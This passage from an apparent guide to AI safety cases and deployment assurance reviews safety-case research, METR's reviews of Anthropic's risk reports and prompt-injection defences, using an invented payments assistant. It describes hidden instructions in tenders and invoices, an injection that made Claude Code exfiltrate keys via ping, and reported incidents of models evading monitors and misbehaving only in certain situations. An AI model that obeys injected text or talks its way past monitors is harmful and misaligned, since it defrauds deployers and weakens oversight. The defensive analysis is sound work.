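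There is a little evidence that a good safety case would have saved the Nimrod. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which concludes that a careful safety case would have avoided the loss. This is believable, because the hazard missing from the actual safety case was fuel close to a very hot pipe. But the conclusion is better evidence for looking for hazards than for the safety-case format. An engineer told to find every place where fuel could meet heat might have found the fault without writing any argument.

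In 2016, Sujan and his co-authors found little wider evidence that safety cases are beneficial. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, but this shows only that the method is popular. Because the benefit is plausible but unproven, it makes sense for a business to spend less on the document and more on people who will challenge it.

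### AI safety cases that start at release

Feakins and colleagues think research on safety cases for advanced AI has drifted into justifying releases after the fact. Their main example is the 2024 framework from Clymer and colleagues, which applies to a "deployment window" and focuses on the decision to deploy. By that stage the developer has already chosen the architecture, the training data and most of the safeguards. A safety case started then can lead the developer to delay the release or add some controls, but it is too late to guide the design.

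In older safety-critical industries, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers who followed this practice would ask before development whether a new architecture is worth its risks, for example if it performs better but less of its reasoning is visible. They would then record what they did about each hazard, what risk remained and who accepted it.

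Feakins and colleagues work through one such chain. A model may help someone make a chemical or biological weapon because its training data includes the relevant science. The developer can't remove all that material, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules. The training may also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and someone has to decide whether to accept that side effect. A reader can question each decision, which is much harder when the developer reports only that the finished model passed a test.

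They also criticise how some of the cases are built. In the early template about cyberattacks, a claim that the AI poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Reviewers can find such gaps by covering up the claim, reading the evidence and writing down what they would conclude from it. If they conclude only that the model failed these 40 tasks, the case still needs an argument for why those failures show there is no risk.

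Feakins and colleagues also object to the scope. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so a safety case built on that definition would not cover a £900 theft. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the harm reaches that size.

The criticism about timing is mostly right, and it applies to deployers too. The payments company cannot influence how its supplier trained the model, but it chooses the assistant's permissions. If the company had listed the hazards before building anything, someone would probably have asked why the assistant needed to edit supplier records. Instead, the red team found the problem in a nearly finished system.

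The proposed alternative is less well supported. Feakins and colleagues illustrate it with an argument about two hazards, using evidence from published research, but have not tried it on a real system. They show that AI safety cases differ from established practice, but it remains an open question whether following that practice would make AI safer.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases in general. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should collect evidence instead of arguing a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has described "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that safety engineers have themselves criticized for years.

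The reply is only half convincing. It shows that the objection doesn't apply to a safety case done well. But the Nimrod safety case came from the tradition that Feakins and colleagues recommend, and it was still a paperwork exercise. Any company with a launch date is tempted to treat its safety case the same way.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has since made a similar argument about the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says AI companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would like outside investigators to spend less time checking claims in a "safety case" and more time forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers could then reach their own conclusions. They could also judge the investigators,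 which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

A business can't stop at gathering evidence, because the finance director needs someone to explain what it means before deciding whether to launch. The business can still follow Greenblatt's advice on the order of work. The payments company could first collect its test logs, fraud records and known faults, then give them all to the reviewer, and only then let the project team draft its argument. The team would still influence what was collected, so the reviewer should be able to ask for more.

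### A worked review: AI and government tenders

Lee and colleagues end their work on safety-case templates with a real application, an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). Two people used to review each tender, until GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between the human reviewer and GPT-4o was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two people. The limit was 5%, so the new arrangement appears to pass and to be slightly more consistent than the old one.

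Comparing the AI system with human reviewers is a reasonable place to start, because tenders have no answer key and, as Lee and colleagues point out, AI often replaces human processes that nobody ever certified. But the comparison measures only agreement, so it can miss errors that the system and the reviewers share.

Suppose each reviewer in a pair wrongly passes or fails 10% of tenders. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 18% of tenders and both be wrong about 1%. If they always make the same errors, they will never disagree, but both will be wrong about 10%. A model and a human who both overrate polished writing would be closer to the second case. The 3.0% also does not show how safe the old process was, a weakness that Lee and colleagues criticise in other authors' baselines. A better test would be to plant known faults in the tenders, such as an expired insurance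 certificate, and count how many each pair missed.

The unit is also unclear. A rate of 2.8% would be 5.6 tenders out of 200, so the figure can't be a simple count of tenders. It may be a share of individual scores, an average over several runs or an average difference in marks. This matters because a small difference in marks may change nothing, while a disagreement about who wins could mean a company loses the contract.

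The paper also uses one symbol for both a rate and a difference between rates, so the meaning of the 5% limit is unclear. Here is what each reading implies if the rates are shares of tenders, with 5.6 rounded up to 6 for the first reading.

| What the 5% might limit | Test result | Upper bound at 95% | Do the tests establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inconsistency rate | 6 in 200, or 3.0% | 5.8% | No |
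| The increase over two human reviewers | A fall of 0.2 percentage points | A rise of about 2.6 points | Yes |

On the first reading, the true rate may well be under 5%, but 200 tenders are too few to show it. The system would have passed with four or fewer inconsistent tenders. It would also have passed with the same rate in a test twice as large, since 12 in 400 has an upper bound of 4.8%. On the second reading, the system passes easily, though the bound is approximate because it treats the two results as independent. But such a limit would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, and it is hard to see why a department would want that.

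The most serious gap is that the reported evidence includes no attack through a supplier's document. Bidders write the documents that the model reads, and a hidden line telling it to award full marks could be worth millions to one of them. White text on a white page would not have influenced the person the model replaced, so using the model adds a hazard that a comparison of ordinary tenders can't detect. The remaining human marker might notice an inflated score, but only if that person marks the tender before seeing the model's score. Testers could measure the effect by submitting pairs of tenders that are identical except for hidden instructions in one, and comparing the scores.

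Lee and colleagues use the case to illustrate a template, so some gaps are unsurprising, but a department that copied the case would also copy its gaps. On this evidence, a reviewer could reasonably let GPT-4o mark tenders alongside two people. It should not replace one of them until it has been tested on tenders with planted faults and hidden instructions.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Few companies publish an outsider's criticism of their safety arguments. Anthropic allowed METR to review part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). That part covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It makes eight claims with supporting arguments, so it is effectively a safety case, although it is not called one. The claims include that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient.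 It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low on 15 July 2026.

Readers need to know the terms of a review to judge how much a favourable finding is worth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state theirs at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

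METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about why, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because a more capable model could make the risk high even if every safeguard stayed the same. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one.

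Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether its models could evade the monitoring of their work inside the company. METR considered the benchmark a poor proxy for this ability. For example, it didn't test whether a model could persuade a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which a model later did in a real incident. Anthropic had also argued that its models were unlikely to have severe misalignment that appeared only in certain situations and that nobody knew about, but the incidents included behaviour of this kind. METR thought that this cast doubt on the whole line of argument.

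The internal version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After seeing these, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested, and that two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items. It also recommended that Anthropic red-team the monitoring system from end to end and add to its list of hazards an AI that corrupts the company's own decisions about safety.

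METR's review was useful, although METR could not check from the document whether the monitors worked. A reviewer with only a document can still find a bad proxy, a missing hazard or a correct conclusion based on faulty reasoning.

Thorough reviews take much more effort. SecureBio, a research group that works on biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months, as 春夏冬 reports. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's estimates. Its agreement is stronger evidence than it would have been after a quick reading, although Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact.

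In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same internal access as its own risk team. Anthropic can no longer block their publications, but it can demand the removal of certain kinds of information, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to tell readers how much access it had.

Giving reviewers wider access does not guarantee that the public sees more. For a review in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with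 a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still have to take much of its judgement on trust, which is the situation Cotra wants to avoid.

A deployer's internal auditors can copy the better habits at no cost. They can state what they saw and who could edit their report, judge the conclusion separately from the reasons for it, and record how the argument changed. For example, when Anthropic planned to revise part of its February report, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one and an appendix on the differences between them.

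### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What finding would have stopped the launch? The Nimrod's safety case began from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. If the writers can't name a result that would have changed their minds, the reviewer should send the case back.

2. Who wrote it, and did the people who run the system help? Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss knew that the Nimrod case existed. The reviewer should ask an accounts clerk at the payments company to explain what the case expects clerks to do.

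3. What did the safety case change in the design? Feakins and colleagues criticise cases that only justify a finished system. The answer should be something concrete, such as a permission that the engineers removed.

4. What is the worst thing that could happen, and where does the case deal with it? The reviewer should write down an answer before reading the argument. The Nimrod case did not address the lack of fire suppression beside a hot pipe, and METR found a hazard missing from Anthropic's list.

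5. What does each number count? In the tender case, 2.8% of 200 tenders is not a whole number of tenders. The reviewer should ask for the raw counts, the unit and the exact meaning of the limit.

6. Does the test measure what the claim is about? Agreement between reviewers does not show that they chose the right tender, and a benchmark of covert abilities did not show whether a model could talk its way past a monitor.

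7. Does the result still meet the limit at its upper bound? Six inconsistent tenders in 200 do not establish a rate below 5%. The reviewer should also ask who set the limit and whether they had already seen the result.

8. Has anyone attacked the system through material that outsiders write? The tender evidence included no such attack, even though bidders have an obvious motive. For the payments assistant, that material includes every email and attachment.

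9. Which objections are still open, and who accepted them? Some 40% of the Nimrod's risks were open or poorly controlled when officials signed. The reviewer should read the open items first and confirm that the person who accepted each one understood it.

10. If the conclusion is right, is it right for the reason given? METR accepted that Anthropic's risk was low but credited the models' limited abilities. The payments assistant might have lost no money only because no criminal has noticed it yet.

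11. What could the reviewer not see, test or publish? METR answered this at the top of its reviews. An internal auditor should do the same, and name anyone who had the power to change the auditor's report.

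## Fixing faults and keeping the evidence current

A red-team finding shows one way to make one version of an application fail. The company has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. After launch it has to keep checking, because the model, the company's data and criminals' methods will all change.

### Ranking findings and tracing causes

Engineers can rarely fix everything before a launch date, so the company ranks its findings by consequence (the size of the loss and whether anyone can reverse it) and ease (how often the attack works, what access it needs and how many tries an attacker gets). If someone might exploit a fault on purpose, consequence should come first, because an attacker can keep trying until even an unreliable attack works. For faults that need no attacker, frequency matters as much as consequence. The findings below are invented and listed in order of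 priority.

| Invented finding | Consequence | Ease | Cause within the company's control | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice changes a supplier's bank details | £900 stolen, and later invoices go to the thief too | 6 of 20 runs, from a real supplier's mailbox | The assistant can edit supplier records | Remove the permission |
| A payment reference reveals another supplier's price | Nobody can take the price back | 2 of 50 runs, from any supplier | The assistant writes the reference freely | Have ordinary code copy in the invoice number |
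| A reminder makes the assistant pay an invoice twice | The supplier usually returns the money | 3 in 100 reminders, with no attacker | Nothing checks for repeated invoice numbers | Send repeats to a clerk |
| Hidden text puts "pineapple" in a summary | None by itself | 15 of 20 runs, from anyone | The instructions don't mark outside text as untrusted | Mark it, and accept what remains |

The "pineapple" attack is the easiest and ranks last, but it exploits the same weakness as the theft, which is that the model follows instructions in an email. The theft costs money only because the application also lets the model edit supplier records. Engineers looking for a cause should therefore ask what would have prevented the loss even if the model was fooled.

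*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, traces eleven real attacks in this way. In one, instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them out with "ping", a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly ran ping without it. Teaching the model to distrust that file would have stopped only this attack, while restricting ping would also have stopped others that sent data out the same way. In all eleven cases information could flow somewhere it should not, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed.

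### Choosing a repair

The company can change the model's instructions, add a filter, remove a permission or require someone's approval. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against five kinds of pre-written prompt injection, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated office tasks. The results below are averages.

| Kind of repair | Defence tested | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks finished under attack |
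|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Instructions | Mark outside text as data | 29.1% | 43.3% |
| Instructions | Repeat the user's request after the outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Limits on actions | CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Retraining | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% |

CaMeL has one model plan the actions from the user's request alone, while another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. Because the plan is already fixed, an instruction in an email can't add an action to it. Retraining did better on both measures, but He and colleagues designed that method themselves, and most deployers can't retrain a supplier's model. The filters would probably do worse against a determined attacker than they did here, since attacks adapted to a particular defence have beaten most published defences.

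Filters can also make an agent less useful, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. When PromptGuard flags a document, it discards the whole document, including the parts the user needs. Against attacks that imitated the chat's formatting, it cut the success rate to 0.2%, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 32% when it had no defence.

Limits on what an application can do are more reliable than limits on what it says, mainly because there are fewer actions than wordings. A criminal can phrase a false claim of approval in endless ways, and a filter has to recognise each one. A payment has a payee and an amount, and the bank interface can check both without interpreting the email. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also favours safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it calls language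 models "inherently confusable" and expects some risk of injection to remain whatever product a company buys. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports a useful rule from the same advice, that a model should have no more privileges than the people it is dealing with. A supplier can't edit the company's records, so an assistant shouldn't be able to edit them while reading a supplier's email.

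*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that these limits are easier to tighten safely. If engineers remove an action from the permitted list, everything the list already excluded stays excluded. Adding a sentence to the system prompt, however, may stop one attack and make another easier.

The evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four of six agents broke the limits on their role despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Requiring signed messages between agents then cut the success rate of injected messages from 31% to 2.8%. But *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from either of two controls on agents' actions, while a model trained to resist injection did help. *INFUSE* confines this conclusion to its own adaptations of the controls. The result is still a warning that a limit works only if it covers the action the attacker needs. For example,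 a rule that restricts the payments assistant to paying suppliers would not stop a fraudulent payment.

Approval works best for rare decisions. If 30 suppliers a month change their bank details, finance staff can phone all 30. But a clerk who has to approve thousands of small payments will approve most of them out of habit, and the company will lose the saving it wanted.

### Testing the repair

The engineers start by repeating the original attack from the saved record. The invented bank-details attack worked in 6 of 20 runs. If the repair had done nothing and the true success rate were 30%, nine failed attempts in a row would happen only 4% of the time. But 6 in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of 12%, and it would take 24 failed attempts in a row to bring the probability down to about 5% at that rate. If the repair removed a permission, an engineer can also check directly that the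 assistant no longer has it.

Someone who has not seen the repair should then write new variants of the attack. Changing the supplier's name or the amount adds little. A better variant replaces the claim that finance has approved the change with a fake system notice, or moves the claim from the invoice to a follow-up email.

The last check is whether ordinary work still gets done. A study by He and colleagues found that after one common kind of retraining, a Llama model finished 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. City Developments' repair to its chatbot had a milder side effect, which only a second round of tests revealed. At the payments company, a filter that held back every email containing the words "bank account" would stop the theft but also hold back most of the invoices. To check a fix for such side effects, the company could rerun last month's invoices and count how many more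 of them now go to a clerk.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work and retraining the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to test whether a larger collection of attacks makes the model more resistant.

Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. Using each collection, He and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the model, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies with 40 different tasks. Two of the three could revise their text about 250 times per task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse, with 19 of the 40 tasks hijacked under the most successful attack, compared with 11 for the other copy.

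They repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy correct actions instead of earning rewards for them.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
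| Qwen, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. He et al. attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

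To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the technique behind each attack, and condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. Another model then scored how well the list explained attacks of a new kind. As the collections grew, RL-Hammer's score soon levelled off and PISmith's stagnated or fell. He and colleagues also built a tool that earns an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen, and gave the best defence in every set-up. A large collection therefore does no harm as long as it contains enough different techniques.

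The test is too small to prove much about the effect of collecting more attacks. If the two results for Qwen with rewards were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 against 11 roughly one time in ten. The other gaps are one or two tasks. On Llama, the tools collected almost equal numbers of attacks (1,783 and 1,671), so those two set-ups hardly test the effect. Simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on an unprotected Qwen, so the rates describe known weak spots. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

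The explanation is still plausible, and acting on it takes little effort. The payments company should group its successful attacks by technique before repairing anything. Different techniques may need separate repairs, but one repair is enough for three hundred successes that all rely on a false claim of approval. *AutoPI* notes that coverage has recently become an explicit goal in tests of agents. One tool, ASPIRE, counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Google's red-teaming pipeline for Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, though Google has not published figures for how many it covers.

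### What makes evidence stale

A test result describes the version the testers attacked, under the conditions at the time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, frozen set of important tests and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever the model, prompts, document search or documents change substantially, and the company then accepts the change or rolls it back. *RADE* (2026) advises adding new tests each time, because a frozen set can't reveal a problem that nobody had thought of when they froze it.

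These re-test triggers for the payments assistant are invented.

| What changes | Invented example | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | The frozen set, fresh attacks and a month of ordinary invoices |
| Prompt | Engineers reword the rule on duplicate invoices | The frozen set, and new variants of attacks that the old wording resisted |
| Tools or permissions | The assistant gains access to the staff calendar | The hazard list first, then attacks through the calendar |
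| Data | The company adds 2,000 contracts to the archive | Attempts to extract prices, and searches for the right contract |
| Users | Fifty Polish suppliers join | Attacks and ordinary invoices in Polish, even though a clerk should see them all |
| Attack methods | The mail filter catches a new kind of fraud | That method, within a week |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Six months pass | A new exercise with human testers |

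Teams often change the model and the prompt together, because a new model needs new wording. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls this the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether the model or the prompt caused a new fault, or whether one is masking a fault in the other.

### Updates that the deployer does not control

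A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4's answers without any change to the interface. One misrouted up to 16% of requests. The paper also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Ordinary monitoring of errors and response times would miss many such changes. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that starts to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first, and weeks pass before anyone works out why customers are less satisfied.

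Chishti and colleagues want deployers to inspect each model update as they would a new part. The deployer writes down what the model must do, groups tests by risk, and holds back any update that fails a group. An overall score isn't enough, because better prose could offset less accurate account numbers. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, they found that results changed most between versions on tasks with strict output formats. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so randomness could also explain the failure.

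*RADE* proposes a simple measure of change:

```
drift = share of test inputs on which the new version
        makes a different decision from the old version
```

Suppose the payments company runs 2,000 old invoices through both versions. Fifteen that used to go to a clerk are now paid automatically, and fifteen that used to be paid automatically now go to a clerk. The number of automatic payments has not changed, but drift is 1.5%, and a clerk can read all 30 invoices in an hour or two. The company should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 1.2% of invoices, a drift of 1.5% is mostly noise. Drift doesn't count invoices that both versions pay but in different amounts, so the company also has to compare amounts and payees.

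A company can hold back an update only if the supplier keeps the old version available. Contract terms can help ensure this. If an update arrives anyway, the company may have to stop automatic payments until the tests are done.

### Safety cases that people update in use

A safety case soon becomes outdated if nobody revises it as the system changes after launch. According to Lee and colleagues, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this problem for advanced AI by linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that software can help people see which claims need revising.

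Cârlan and colleagues call these measurements safety performance indicators. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues trace the term to UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). Each indicator belongs to a claim, which is in doubt if the measurement crosses a set threshold. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed thefts. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting payments that the bank interface blocked.

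| Invented indicator | Claim it belongs to | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts by the assistant to pay an unlisted account (leading) | Automatic payments reach only accounts on the approved list | More than five in a week | Read the emails behind them, and repeat the attack tests |
| Wrong amounts or duplicates in a weekly sample of 200 automatic payments (leading) | The assistant gets fewer than one payment in 1,000 wrong | Two in a week | Check for a model update, and send invoices to clerks until someone finds the cause |
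| Listed accounts found to have taken fraudulent payments (lagging) | At most two a year do so, and staff stop each within 30 days | One | Review how the account got onto the list. Suspend automatic payments after a second. |

A payment that actually reached an unlisted account would disprove the first claim outright, so automatic payments should stop at once.

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and say that how to set them is an unsolved problem. In simple cases, the effects of a threshold can be calculated. If the assistant gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, a weekly sample of 200 payments will contain at least one error in 18% of weeks, so a threshold of one error would cause about nine false alarms a year. A threshold of two would cause about one. If the error rate rose to 1%, the threshold of two would have a 60% chance of catching the change in the first week and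 an 84% chance within two weeks.

*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors report only whether a system has broken a limit, without saying how confident anyone should now be. Herd and colleagues offer a way to calculate this. They divide opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

```
belief      = good results ÷ (good results + bad results + 2)
disbelief   = bad results  ÷ (good results + bad results + 2)
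uncertainty = 2            ÷ (good results + bad results + 2)
```

After 300 good days, belief in the claim is 99.3%. One bad day would lower it only to 99.0%, which is far too small a drop if the bad day involved a theft. Herd and colleagues therefore add an immediate penalty for each breach, and accept that the result no longer follows the usual rules of probability. They have demonstrated the method on simulated driving software that detects traffic cones. The payments company has so few claims that a list of thresholds that someone reviews every week would probably work as well.

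Indicators cover only the problems that someone chose to measure, so the company also needs a short incident report whenever a clerk, supplier or customer notices something odd. The report should name the claim that the incident casts doubt on, or record that no claim covers it. Incidents that no claim covers matter more, because they show that the hazard list is incomplete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

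Rollback has to be fast. The same review reports that in 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A monthly check would not catch a fault like that in time, so the payments assistant should stop automatically if the total it pays in an hour is far above normal. The company also needs a fallback, and the most dependable one is to have clerks approve every invoice. This works only if the company still employs enough clerks and practises switching to them.

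### Cost and automatic approval

Keeping evidence current takes a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, to examine one version of one argument. He et al. tested adaptive attacks on only 40 tasks because trying both attacks on all 420 could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence. A deployer can't repeat such work after every change, but it could run the frozen set daily, run new attacks when the model or permissions change, and pay for an outside review only when the argument changes, for example if the £1,000 limit rises to £10,000.

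Automation reduces the work of keeping evidence current, and some proposals would also automate the decision to release. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, describes a "living" safety case built into the software that releases new versions. Each piece of evidence carries a digital fingerprint of the exact component it describes, so evidence about an old model can't be mistaken for evidence about a new one. The software then permits or blocks each release according to a written policy. In one example, the policy requires a score above 0.95 for resisting jailbreaks. Zhao argues that human approval can't keep up with teams that release new models weekly or daily.

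The fingerprint is a good idea, though a deployer that reaches a model through a supplier's interface has no file to fingerprint. Automatic permission is harder to defend. A score of 0.95 against last year's attacks doesn't measure resistance to a method that criminals invented last week, and checking a release against a policy won't reveal a hazard that the policy omits. A named person also has to accept the residual risk. The payments company changes its assistant only a few times a year, so it gains little by skipping that person's approval. It should let software block a release or stop payments without human approval, and require the finance director's signature to start them again.

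## Judging a supplier's evidence

Most companies buy their AI, so much of the evidence in their safety cases comes from suppliers with an interest in making the sale. Even honest, detailed evidence can describe a different system from the one the buyer will run. The payments company, suppliers and contracts in the examples below are invented.

### What each document covers

| Document | What it covers | What the deployer still has to find out |
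|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's tests of a model, usually before release | How the model behaves with the deployer's own data, tools and permissions |
| Red-team summary | Selected results from an attack exercise | Whether the attackers, settings and number of tries resemble its own situation |
| Penetration test report | Weaknesses in the supplier's servers, logins and networks, within an agreed scope | Whether the model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, unless the scope included that |
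| Certificate or audit report | Management processes or controls, and sometimes tests of the product | Whether the scope includes the product on offer |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the argument's assumptions are true in its own business |

Suppliers rarely provide a safety case. Anthropic's August risk report comes close to one, but it concerns catastrophic harm, so a finance director can't use it to decide about a £900 payment.

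A short summary can also leave out which kind of attack a figure describes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. For instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the failure rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The payments assistant mainly faces hidden instructions. Neither figure is the probability of a real breach, which also depends on what criminals send and what the application lets the model do.

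### Reading one system card as a buyer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long, but a buyer worried about fraudulent invoices can start with the nine pages on prompt injection. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users. Anthropic ran the injection tests on Fable and many of the other tests on Mythos, so a buyer has to check which version each result is for.

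These are the main injection results for Fable 5.1. Except in the first row, the percentages are shares of all tries, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from past competitions | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
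| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

A salesperson could truthfully quote either 0% or 57% from this table.

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan, which built both automated attackers, trained the second one for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. That judgement is fair for an assistant that exists only inside one company, but if the assistant is an off-the-shelf product, a criminal can buy a copy and practise on it too.

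The safeguards in the coding rows are probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. They would therefore do little to stop a thief who can keep sending emails and needs only one payment.

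The buyer also has to find out whether those safeguards would run on its own requests. Anthropic uses the probes in many of its products, but a company building its own assistant on the model may not get them. The standing instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, improved how the model handled harmful requests. A company that writes its own system prompt may not see the same improvement.

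The payments company also needs to check which model answered the requests. When a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) suspects a cybersecurity or biology risk, an older model may answer in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. This implies that attackers hijacked it nearly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is a good result, but the classifier determined which requests Fable answered, so it doesn't establish that Fable would have resisted the others. Ordinary invoices should seldom trigger such a switch, but the payments company should still ask whether it can happen on its account and whether the logs would record it.

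No test in the table closely matches the payments assistant, which reads emails and calls tools. The fixed attacks included tool use, and none succeeded there even after 15 tries. But Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance, and its tests with adaptive attackers covered only coding and graphical interfaces. The browser test reused attacks that testers had developed against an older model. None succeeded in 110 scenarios, but at 95% confidence the success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.7%. The payments company would have to commission the most relevant test itself.

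### Headlines, caveats and corrections

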